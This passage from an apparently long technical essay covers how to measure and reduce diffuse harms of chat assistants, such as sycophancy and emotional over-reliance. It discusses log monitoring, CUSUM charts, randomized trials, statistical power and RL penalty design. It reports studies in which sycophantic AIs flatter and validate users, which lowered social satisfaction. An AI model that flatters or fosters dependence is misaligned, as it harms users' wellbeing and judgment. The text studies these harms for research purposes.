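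A more common sign of the same problem is much easier to track. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, and detecting a 10% relative rise in that share would take about 19,000 conversations per period on that subject alone. But a broader category contains more borderline cases, so a rise in it may be weak evidence of serious harm.

Before release, a developer can estimate the rate of a rare behaviour from fewer samples by making the behaviour more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful responses more often, then weighted each response to reflect how likely the original model was to write it. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. The method estimates how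 often a model misbehaves on a given prompt, but the developer still needs logs to find out how often real users send that prompt.

### A rising rate with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time. They used conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in this data between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

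The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 probably doesn't explain the rise on its own. The timing roughly matches, but the rise continued over several months, and if the new models were the only cause, the rate should have jumped when they came out.

A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain the rise either. High-risk subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within them. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, and signs of vulnerability did increase substantially. Or the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed.

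The rate could even have risen because the models improved. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations a month, of which 300 have disempowerment potential and 4,000 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, users rate only 8,000 conversations, and the same 300 make up 3.75% of the total instead of 3%.

Sharma and colleagues cannot attribute the increase to any single cause and conclude that several probably contributed. Rating a random sample of all conversations every month with the same classifier would rule out changes in who leaves feedback as a cause, but it would not separate changes in the model from changes in its users.

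### Watching for slow drift

Once a developer has a regular random sample, it needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. Comparing each month with the one before works poorly for diffuse harms, because a prevalence that grows by 1% a month would never look unusual but would rise by more than 80% in five years.

A *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, is a standard tool for this problem. Each week, the developer compares the number of flags with a fixed baseline and divides the difference by the normal week-to-week variation, measured as a standard deviation. Call the result z. The chart keeps a running total:

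new total = max(0, old total + z − 0.5)

In ordinary weeks, subtracting 0.5 pulls the total back towards zero. If the number of flags stays slightly too high, the small excesses add up until the total passes a limit, often set at 5, and triggers an alarm.

For example, suppose a developer rates 1.5 million conversations a week and normally gets 1,140 flags, with a standard deviation of 34. The flag rate then rises by 3% and stays there. The extra 34 flags would not stand out in any one week. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the baseline would take 44 weeks on average to go off, while the CUSUM chart would take about 10. If nothing had changed, the CUSUM chart would give a false alarm about once in 18 years.

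In real logs, flag counts may vary with school terms and holidays, so the developer should estimate the standard deviation from past weeks rather than assume that all variation is chance. It also has to keep the baseline fixed, because updating it every month would hide the gradual change that the chart is supposed to detect. If the developer upgrades the model that rates conversations, it should have both versions rate the same conversations for a while, or it may mistake stricter ratings for a decline in the assistant's behavior.

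An alarm shows only that the flag rate has changed. Separate charts for each subject and model version would narrow down the cause. But more charts mean more false alarms, so each chart would need a higher limit.

### Linking one user's conversations

All these methods can miss a person who asks about a quarrel every week for a year, because they rate each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues rated single transcripts because privacy restrictions prevented them from following users, and they list this as an important limitation.

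Single transcripts cannot show how a harm is distributed across users. Suppose 100,000 users have ten conversations each and a classifier flags 1% of the million conversations. The 10,000 flags could belong to 10,000 people with one flag each, or to 1,000 people whose every conversation was flagged. The prevalence per conversation is the same in both cases, but the second is much more worrying if the harm accumulates. OpenAI has reported emotional reliance as a share of users as well as a share of messages, which gives some idea of how widely it is spread.

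Linking a user's conversations would settle this question. It would also let a developer see whether an assistant treats people differently as they keep returning, and whether a user later regretted a message it drafted for them.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses linked data of this kind from a study in which 110 people chatted weekly for four weeks with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions. A language model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed and each reply by its type. Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. This trend can't be detected from a single reply, since plenty of good replies contain no question. The decline may be harmless, because a chatbot that remembers a user's situation has less need to ask about it.

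The labelling model recognised follow-up questions fairly well, with a sensitivity and precision of 80%. It found only 29–34% of replies that pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user to other help, although 85–92% of the replies it put in this category belonged there. If those figures hold for the whole dataset, such replies were roughly three times as common as the labels suggest. The labels can still show trends correctly if the model misses the same share of replies every week. But if a chatbot's referrals became more explicit, the model would catch more of them, and they would seem more frequent even if their number hadn't changed.

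Linking a person's conversations poses a serious privacy risk. One conversation about a quarrel may identify nobody, but a year of conversations about the same person's family, job and health could easily identify them. Clio's rule against small clusters is little help, because few people have a similar year of conversations. The technical means to link conversations already exist. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts.

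As a compromise, the developer could keep only a count of flags for each user. A classifier would update the count after each conversation, and the developer would delete the text on the normal schedule. The counts would show whether flags are concentrated among a few users, though a record that someone has seemed severely vulnerable six times is itself sensitive. The developer could also add random noise to published totals to give them differential privacy. The noise would barely affect a total over a million users but could hide a pattern that affects only 50.

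### Detecting emotional over-reliance

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to donate their chat histories. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) used donated histories from Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services. After removing pure role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

They define *emotional overreliance* as relying on an AI for emotional support in a way that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that might indicate it, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, or claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs. They listed 35 harms separately, such as distress and withdrawal from other people, which let them examine how often the behaviours and harms occur together without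 assuming that reliance is harmful.

Human annotators found at least one of the 14 behaviours in 63.2% of the transcripts and an observable harm linked to the AI in 10.5%. The first figure is weak evidence of harm, because more than 60% of all instances were of the two most common behaviours, which were talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion (for example, by asking it for stories about its life as a spy). The participants used companion services and chose to donate their chats, so both figures are poor estimates for general assistants. Anthropic found severe reliance or dependency in about 1 in 2,500 Claude.ai conversations.

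The behaviours were very unevenly distributed. Only 9.8% of user messages contained one, and just five transcripts accounted for 60.7% of those messages.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether openly available language models could detect each behaviour. They ran the models on their own computers so that the donated chats never left their control. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup met their modest standard, though some of the behaviours came from only two to four transcripts.

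Their test sets contained one positive example for every four negatives, which makes precision look much better than it would be in real logs. For example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% precision on such a set wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives. Claims that nothing but the AI would do appeared 16 times in 12,726 user messages. At that frequency, the same detector would find about 14 of the 16 and raise about 318 false alarms, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. Precision in real logs would probably be higher than 4%, because half of the negatives in the test were deliberately difficult. The researchers warn against applying their precision figures to real traffic.

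No setup detected compulsive return to the AI, or statements that the user no longer needed to talk to other people. The annotators had found only one instance of compulsive return, so the test is weak evidence about whether models could learn to recognise it. The detectors also read at most five messages before and after the one they were judging, but a compulsive habit may show only in how often someone comes back over weeks. Many of the donated histories were too short to contain such a habit. Among the 63 people whose data had usable timestamps, half had histories spanning less than about two and a half hours.

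## Testing whether repeated use causes the harm

Suppose a developer links each user's conversations and finds that the people who talk to its assistant most are also the loneliest. The assistant may have made them lonely, loneliness may have led them to the assistant, or a move to a new city may have caused both. All three would produce the same pattern in the logs, so reading more conversations would not show which explanation is right. Retraining the assistant would reduce loneliness only if the assistant caused at least some of it.

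A *panel study*, which surveys the same people repeatedly, helps a little because it can show which change came first, and a cause has to come before its effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the news site PsyPost, 26% to 30% of them used chatbots socially at any given time. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

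This suggests that isolation and chatbot use may each increase the other, but the evidence that chatbot use increases isolation depends on the measure. Chatbot use predicted later isolation when the measure was a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, disconnected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. A third cause could also explain the order of events. Someone whose marriage is slowly failing might turn to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July without the chatbot having contributed.

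A randomized trial deals with this problem by assigning assistants to people at random. People with failing marriages are then equally likely to end up in any group, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is the likely cause.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind, randomly assigning 1,400 US adults to four groups. One group discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI that supported their views, one with a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one with a challenging AI that argued back. The fourth group had no AI conversations and only answered surveys at the start and end. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three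 weeks.

All three AIs used the same version of GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter users without being told to, the researchers used a second model call to remove any remaining validation from the neutral AI's replies. They also chose topics where validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The trial therefore probably involved more sycophancy per week than ordinary use does, but over a much shorter period.

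At the end, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). Both groups still preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group (0.19 standard deviations). Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in time spent with other people, feeling understood by them, intellectual humility or emotional well-being.

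Neither of the two positive findings is conclusive. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, which the researchers had planned to examine but not as a main test of the trial. Participants answered the advice question about the particular chatbot they had used, so part of the difference may just mean that people liked the sycophantic chatbot more than others liked the neutral one, not that they had come to value their friends' advice less.

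The timing also fits poorly with simple accumulation. The shift in advice preferences appeared early and persisted, whereas an additive harm should have kept growing. Participants did feel increasingly understood by their AI, and this measure rose faster in the sycophantic group. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so the users must have changed. Ibrahim and colleagues don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months.

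In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI as the one they would most like to keep talking to. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Training on these people's preference comparisons would have rewarded the behaviour that seems to have lowered satisfaction in the longer trial.

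### How small an effect a trial can detect

To compare the averages of two groups with 5% significance and 80% power, researchers need about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group, where d is the true difference in standard deviations. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference that a trial of a given size can reliably detect:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 / n)

With 350 people per group, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is about 0.21, so the sycophancy trial was barely large enough to detect the effects it reported. A trial of that size would miss a true effect of 0.05 nine times out of ten. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 6,300 people per group, or 25,000 for a trial with four groups.

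An effect of 0.05 standard deviations could still matter. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the loneliest 5% of users need help, and an assistant raises everyone's score by that much. The share of users who need help then rises from 5% to about 5.5%. Among 100 million users, that is roughly 500,000 more people.

A null result therefore does not rule out a diffuse harm, and is better read as a range of possible effects. With 350 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.15 on either side of the estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that sycophantic AI changed time spent with others by −0.03, so by this rough calculation the true effect could be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.12. The trial provides good evidence against a large withdrawal from other people but almost no evidence about a small one.

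Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 350 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least three times too large. The true effects of sycophantic AI may therefore be smaller than the estimates of 0.19 and 0.20.

Measuring the outcome both before and after the trial can reduce the number of people needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the required sample, from 6,300 per group to about 3,200.

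### Trials that found no overall effect

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

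Accounts of the results differ, partly because the paper changed. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use. The October 2025 update, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

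The finding about heavy users has the same problem as the logs. The trial randomly assigned participants to text or voice, but they chose how long to talk, and those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The null result does not rule out small differences between modes. If the groups were equal in size, each mode had about 327 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.22 but not reliably a smaller one. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also could not show whether using it at all was harmful.

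*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from the same trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Both barely changed in the non-personal group. Together with the sycophancy trial, this suggests that a few weeks of use can change where people say they would go for support. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that whether people actually go there is a separate question.

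To test the effect of using a chatbot, a trial needs a group that doesn't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The researchers found no significant differences in loneliness, social health or participants' own ratings of how the activity had affected their relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey a month later, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing after the trial, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting.

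That last result is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming for people who did not seek them out. The other null results are weak evidence because only 155 people completed the trial, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, which the researchers consider a possible cause for concern. However, these participants mostly described the effect as positive. The researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike, and the same correlation appeared, though more weakly, among people who played word games.

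Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes research in which AI companions reduced loneliness more than control activities did, and about as much as talking to a person. But in a two-week trial with first-semester students, summarized by Metko, loneliness fell only among those who exchanged messages with a human peer, not among those who wrote to a supportive chatbot or kept a journal. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper, one of the largest causal tests so far, in which chatbot users became lonelier and less satisfied with life than a control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

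Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The research on AI companions compared loneliness before and after people used the chatbot. Someone can feel better right after a conversation and still be lonelier a month later, for example because they talked to the chatbot instead of calling a friend.

### A year on Character.AI

Researchers have mostly relied on panel studies to examine effects over longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Both surveys asked how much chatting had become part of users' daily lives, whether they used the chatbots for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

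People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and by then they also used them more for companionship and confided in them more. Once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use, initial use had no significant direct association with later well-being. The two were linked indirectly, through heavy use at the second survey, which was associated with lower well-being. People who were heavy users at that point also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for most of the link.

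These results are consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but the figures for later use, time with others and later well-being all come from the second survey. The data would look much the same if people had become depressed during the year and, as a result, withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot.

The indirect associations were also tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of initial use. If the true causal effect were −0.025, a trial in which one group used chatbots one standard deviation more than the other would need about 25,000 people per group to detect it. None of the trials above with published group sizes had groups nearly that large.

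### Drop-out and uneven effects

Only 37% of the Character.AI participants answered the second survey. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction when predicting later use, but any correction for the missing answers depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

Drop-out can undo the benefit of randomization even when most participants stay. Suppose 16% of the group using a sycophantic AI quits, and those who quit would have scored 0.3 standard deviations lower on well-being than those who stayed. If the people who quit the neutral group are typical of that group, comparing only those who stayed makes the sycophantic AI look better by 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.05 standard deviations, which is enough to completely hide a small diffuse harm.

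In the sycophancy trial, 15.7% of participants in the AI groups did not complete all 12 sessions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in drop-out between conditions, which makes the comparison of sycophantic and neutral AI more credible. They also kept people in their assigned groups for the analysis even if they had stopped taking part (*intention-to-treat*). Their method for handling missing answers assumes that people who left would have answered like similar people who stayed. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the 85% who finished, as they had planned.

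An average can also hide a much larger effect on a few people. Suppose a behaviour increases loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations in one user in ten and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.05, so a trial would need 6,300 people per group to detect it. If researchers could identify the susceptible users beforehand, they would need only 63 per group. But if they tested 20 irrelevant ways of dividing the participants, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" subgroup by luck. They should therefore choose a few subgroups before seeing the data.

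Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This null result is also weak, because if a characteristic splits groups of 350 in half, the effects in the two halves must differ by about 0.42 standard deviations to be reliably detectable, twice the threshold for the overall effect. Guingrich and Graziano similarly found no greater impact on psychologically vulnerable users, but they compared groups of only 31 and 47 people.

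The people most at risk may not take part in trials. Mitchell and colleagues, in an August 2026 survey paper on long-term measurement, point out that trials depend on people who are willing to use a chatbot on schedule while researchers log their conversations. Participants who know they are being logged may also behave differently, and someone who normally confides in an assistant at two in the morning may not do so during a study.

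### Varying the dose

Comparing a very sycophantic assistant with a neutral one shows whether a large change in behaviour matters, but a developer is more likely to choose between an assistant that gives undue reassurance in 10% of replies and one that does so in 8%. To predict the effect of a small change, researchers can run a *dose–response* trial, which assigns participants to assistants with different levels of the same behaviour.

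For example, four groups might receive undue reassurance in 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of replies. If loneliness rises in a straight line with that share, the harm is additive over that range, and the slope gives the harm per unduly reassuring reply. If the line gets steeper, later reassurance may do more harm because of the earlier reassurance. If it flattens, the first few reassuring replies do most of the harm. Researchers can estimate the slope of a straight line most precisely by putting most participants in the lowest and highest groups, but they need the middle groups to check that the line is straight.

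Mitchell and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues repeatedly exposed people to relationship-seeking models and studied whether the people became psychologically dependent. Kirk's team used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. With these vectors, researchers can vary a behaviour by degrees instead of switching it on or off with a prompt.

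Researchers should compare participants by the dose they were assigned, since the dose they received depends partly on how much they chose to chat. Researchers can estimate the effect of actual use by randomizing something that influences it, such as daily reminders. Suppose the reminders increase use by ten minutes a day, and the group that receives them becomes 0.02 standard deviations lonelier than the group that doesn't. Dividing 0.02 by ten gives an effect of 0.002 standard deviations per extra daily minute, as long as the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use.

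But minutes of use are a crude measure of exposure, because an hour of translation is unlikely to affect someone in the same way as an hour discussing a divorce. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, therefore examined conversation and advice separately from uses such as programming and translation.

### Holdout groups on a live product

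A developer with millions of users can run much larger and longer trials than a university. For example, it can keep a *holdout group*, a randomly selected set of users who don't receive a change for months or years while everyone else does. OpenAI's A/B test of its GPT-4o update recorded users' reactions to the new version, whereas a holdout lasts long enough to show how users are doing later.

If 10,000 people in each group answer a survey about loneliness, the developer can detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Bias may be a harder problem than sample size, because users who have grown attached to the assistant may be more willing to answer the developer's surveys. The developer could instead have a model estimate loneliness from users' messages, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak approximations, tied to the context where researchers developed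 them.

The developer should also give both groups the same updates and vary only the behaviour in question. If the holdout group stays on last year's model, the result combines the effects of every update since. People in the holdout group may still encounter the behaviour in another company's assistant, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

At the end of the experiment, the developer can give both groups the same assistant and keep measuring. If the difference between the groups disappears within days, it probably came from users' current conversations. If it lasts for months, the earlier exposure changed the users, as expected from a history-dependent harm.

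An ordinary holdout can completely miss a frequency-dependent harm. If a model tells nearly every couple to buy a home and this drives up prices, couples in the holdout group face the higher prices too. The developer would have to randomize whole cities, and the precision of the estimate would then depend mainly on the number of cities rather than the number of users in each.

Long holdouts also raise an ethical problem. Once early results suggest that a behaviour is harmful, continuing the trial gives a better estimate of the harm but leaves some users exposed to it. Users' consent to product testing may not cover an experiment on their loneliness. The developer can end the trial sooner by setting a stopping rule in advance or by using a surrogate measure (an early sign that predicts the later harm).

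### Harm per unit of behaviour

To use any of this in training, a developer needs an estimate of the harm per unit of a specific behaviour. Suppose a trial gives one group an assistant with undue reassurance in 30% of replies and another group one with 10%. Each user receives 200 replies, so the first group gets 60 reassuring replies per person and the second gets 20. If the first group ends up 0.04 standard deviations lonelier, then:

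harm per reassuring reply = 0.04 / (60 − 20) = 0.001 standard deviations

With 20,000 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the total effect is about 0.02 to 0.06. The harm per reply could therefore be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, a threefold range even in a trial far larger than the sycophancy trial.

That trial's results are hard to convert in this way. Dividing the 0.20 drop in social satisfaction by 12 conversations gives about 0.017 per conversation, but this assumes that each conversation did the same harm. If satisfaction fell early and then levelled off, as the preference for human advice did, the later conversations may have added no harm. The sycophantic AI also differed from the neutral one in agreeing with users' opinions, endorsing their reasoning and supporting their plans, and the total effect does not show which of these caused the harm.

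A more useful trial would vary one behaviour that a classifier can recognise, and count it with the same classifier that the developer later uses in training. Otherwise, the developer might apply a harm estimated for flattery about a user's worst decisions to every friendly sentence.

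## Turning a total harm into a penalty on each response

Suppose a trial has shown how much lonelier an assistant's reassurance makes its users in total. Reinforcement learning cannot use that figure directly, because it needs a score for each reply. To derive one, the developer first writes down what it wants from the policy as a whole:

objective = R(π) − λ H(π)

R(π) is the total reward the policy π receives over some period, such as a month, and H(π) is the total harm it causes in that period. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward the developer would give up to avoid one unit of harm.

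Each response should then be penalised by λ times its *marginal harm*, the amount by which H would fall if that response had lacked the harmful behaviour and everything else had stayed the same. Removing the behaviour from a response then raises its score only if doing so also raises the objective.

### The marginal harm of one reply

For an additive harm, H is the number of replies with the behaviour times a fixed harm h, so the marginal harm is always h. In the hypothetical trial above, each reassuring reply added 0.001 standard deviations of loneliness. If the developer would give up 20 points of reward to spare one user a full standard deviation of loneliness, then λ is 20 and every reassuring reply loses 0.02 points. At β = 100, this small deduction cuts the share of reassuring replies from 50% to 12%, as in the earlier example.

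When a harm is frequency-dependent, the penalty on one response depends on what the model tells everyone else. Suppose N couples ask whether to rent or buy, the model tells a share p of them to buy, and the total harm is N(p − 0.5)². Changing one reply from "rent" to "buy" raises the harm by almost exactly 2(p − 0.5), so the penalty for "buy" is 0.9 when 95% of couples hear "buy" and zero when half of them do. At 20% the penalty is −0.6, which means the model gets a reward for saying "buy".

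Dividing the total harm evenly among the "buy" replies would give the wrong penalties. When 95% of replies say "buy", each of those would lose about 0.21, less than a quarter of its marginal harm. At 20%, each would lose 0.45, even though more "buy" replies would reduce the harm.

The developer also has to keep recalculating this penalty during training. Suppose the old policy says "buy" to 80% of couples, raters like both answers equally, λ is 1 and β is 10. The marginal harm at 80% is 0.6. If the developer deducts 0.6 throughout training, the share of "buy" falls to about 1%, which is worse because it is farther from 50% than the original 80%. If the developer updates the penalty as the share changes, the share settles at about 56%. It stays above 50% because training also penalizes drifting from the old policy.

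Researchers call objectives like this one *general utilities*. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) covers any differentiable function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an ordinary reward approximates such a function well near the current policy. This justifies using the marginal penalty, but only for small changes to the policy. There is little evidence from language models so far. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment on a language model with only 70 million parameters.

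Suppose a harm is history-dependent, so that m validating replies in a month do a user 0.01m² units of harm. The first reply adds 0.01 units. The tenth raises the total from 0.81 to 1.00, so it adds 0.19. A judge who treats every reply as the first would penalize each one by 0.01, which is a nineteenth of the harm the tenth adds. The penalties for all ten replies would total 0.10, when the harm is 1.00.

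Penalizing the first reply by only 0.01 is right if training also accounts for its effect on later penalties. Without that reply, the user would have received nine validating replies and suffered 0.81 units of harm instead of 1.00. So the first reply also has a marginal harm of 0.19, made up of 0.01 directly and 0.02 for each of the nine later replies that it makes more harmful. An algorithm that maximizes the total reward over the month would attribute the later 0.18 to the first reply. Standard training scores each reply alone, so it would have to penalize each of the ten by 0.19.

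Either way, the developer needs to know how many validating replies each user receives. Suppose nine out of ten users get one a month and the tenth gets ten. The average marginal harm per reply is then about 0.10. A flat penalty of that size would be ten times the marginal harm of a reply to a light user, but just over half the marginal harm of a reply to the heavy user.

### Difference rewards

The idea of rewarding each action for its effect on a total comes from multi-agent learning, in which many separate programs learn to pursue a shared goal. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, compared ways of rewarding such programs, or *agents*. Their preferred method calculates the total G, recalculates it with one agent's action deleted, and gives that agent the difference:

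difference reward = G(all actions) − G(all actions except this one)

Wolpert and colleagues call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never been born. If an agent raises its own difference reward by changing its action, the total rises too. The difference reward is also easier to learn from than the total, because the subtraction removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions.

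They tested the method on 168 simulated agents that each picked one of seven nights to visit a bar, week after week. A night was worth most when six agents came, and less with fewer or more. When each agent received an equal share of its night's value, the overall result got worse over time. When every agent received the total for the week, the group found the best arrangement, but took 6,500 weeks. With the difference reward, the group found it more than 30 times faster. In a version where only one night counted, giving every agent the total took five times as long as the difference reward.

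For a chat model, the replies take the place of the agents. Suppose a developer trains on batches of 10,000 replies, and about half the replies contain undue reassurance that does 0.02 units of harm. The total harm varies randomly between batches, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If every reply were penalized by its batch's total harm, the 0.02 added by its own reassurance would be only one-fiftieth of that standard deviation. A difference reward instead penalizes each reassuring reply by 0.02 and does not penalize the others.

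A real user always gets some reply, so comparing a reply with nothing may seem odd. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes comparing an agent's action with its average action instead, and reports that this is usually easier to learn from. The choice of comparison affects the noise but not the direction of the incentive. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, apply difference rewards to groups of sampled responses.

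### Setting a budget instead of a price

A developer may find it hard to say how much reward a unit of harm is worth, but easier to say how much harm it will accept. It can then set a *harm budget* b and maximize reward subject to H being at most b. During training, it repeatedly measures the harm and adjusts the penalty weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured harm − b))

Suppose the step size is 50, the budget allows a harmful behaviour in 0.5% of replies, and the measured rate is 0.8%. Then λ rises by 50 × 0.003 = 0.15. If the rate later falls to 0.3%, λ falls by 0.10. λ stops changing when the rate equals the budget, or stays at zero if the model meets the budget without a penalty.

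The developer can also use the final λ to judge how strict the budget is. If λ settles at 0.05, tightening the budget slightly would lower reward by about 0.05 points for each harmful reply avoided. If it settles at 50, the budget may be unreasonably strict.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were early to use this method on a language model. Their raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, which gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Separating the questions also seems to have helped the raters agree with each other, which they did 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

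Dai and colleagues initially wanted every response to have a cost below zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. They kept a moving average of the cost and adjusted the logarithm of λ, so λ changes by a percentage and never reaches zero.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the adjustable λ alone, because researchers also added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Their comparison of the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of its effect. The lowest and highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ, as judged by GPT-4.

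Safe RLHF targeted harms such as hate speech and help with crime, which a reader can recognise in one reply, and trained only on single-turn conversations. A cost model trained on the same kind of ratings would miss diffuse harms, for the reasons given above. Limiting the average cost also allows very safe replies to offset a dangerous one. For example, nine replies with a cost of −3 and one with +20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. Limiting the average is right for an additive harm, as long as the score is proportional to the harm and harmless replies score zero.

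### Later versions

Several later methods keep this design but change the limit or how they enforce it. *Safe RLHF-V* extends it to prompts with images, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each of several limits its own λ. A developer could use the latter to limit flattery and dependence separately. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

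*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet its limit with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. That could suit a penalty that has to change often, since the developer would not need to retrain each time.

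*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that GRPO can completely cancel a harm budget's penalty, λ, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four responses to a harmful request earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, where the zeros are the harmful ones. With λ at 3, the rewards become 1, 1, −3 and −3, but after the division the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 with or without the penalty. In Han's experiments, λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model responded harmfully to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% without a budget.

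Leaving out the division solves this problem. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026) instead standardize the reward and each cost separately before combining them. They tested this on school mathematics problems, rewarding short solutions while requiring correct answers in a valid format. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of the problems with their method and 73.1% when they combined the scores before standardizing.

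For diffuse harms, the drawback of standardizing separately is that λ no longer measures reward per unit of harm. A group with tiny differences in harm gets the same weight as a group with large ones. This matters less with a budget, since λ is adjusted until the measured harm meets the limit. A developer who has estimated the harm per reply in a trial and wants the penalty to equal that estimate should not divide by the standard deviation.

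### When the harm measure is biased

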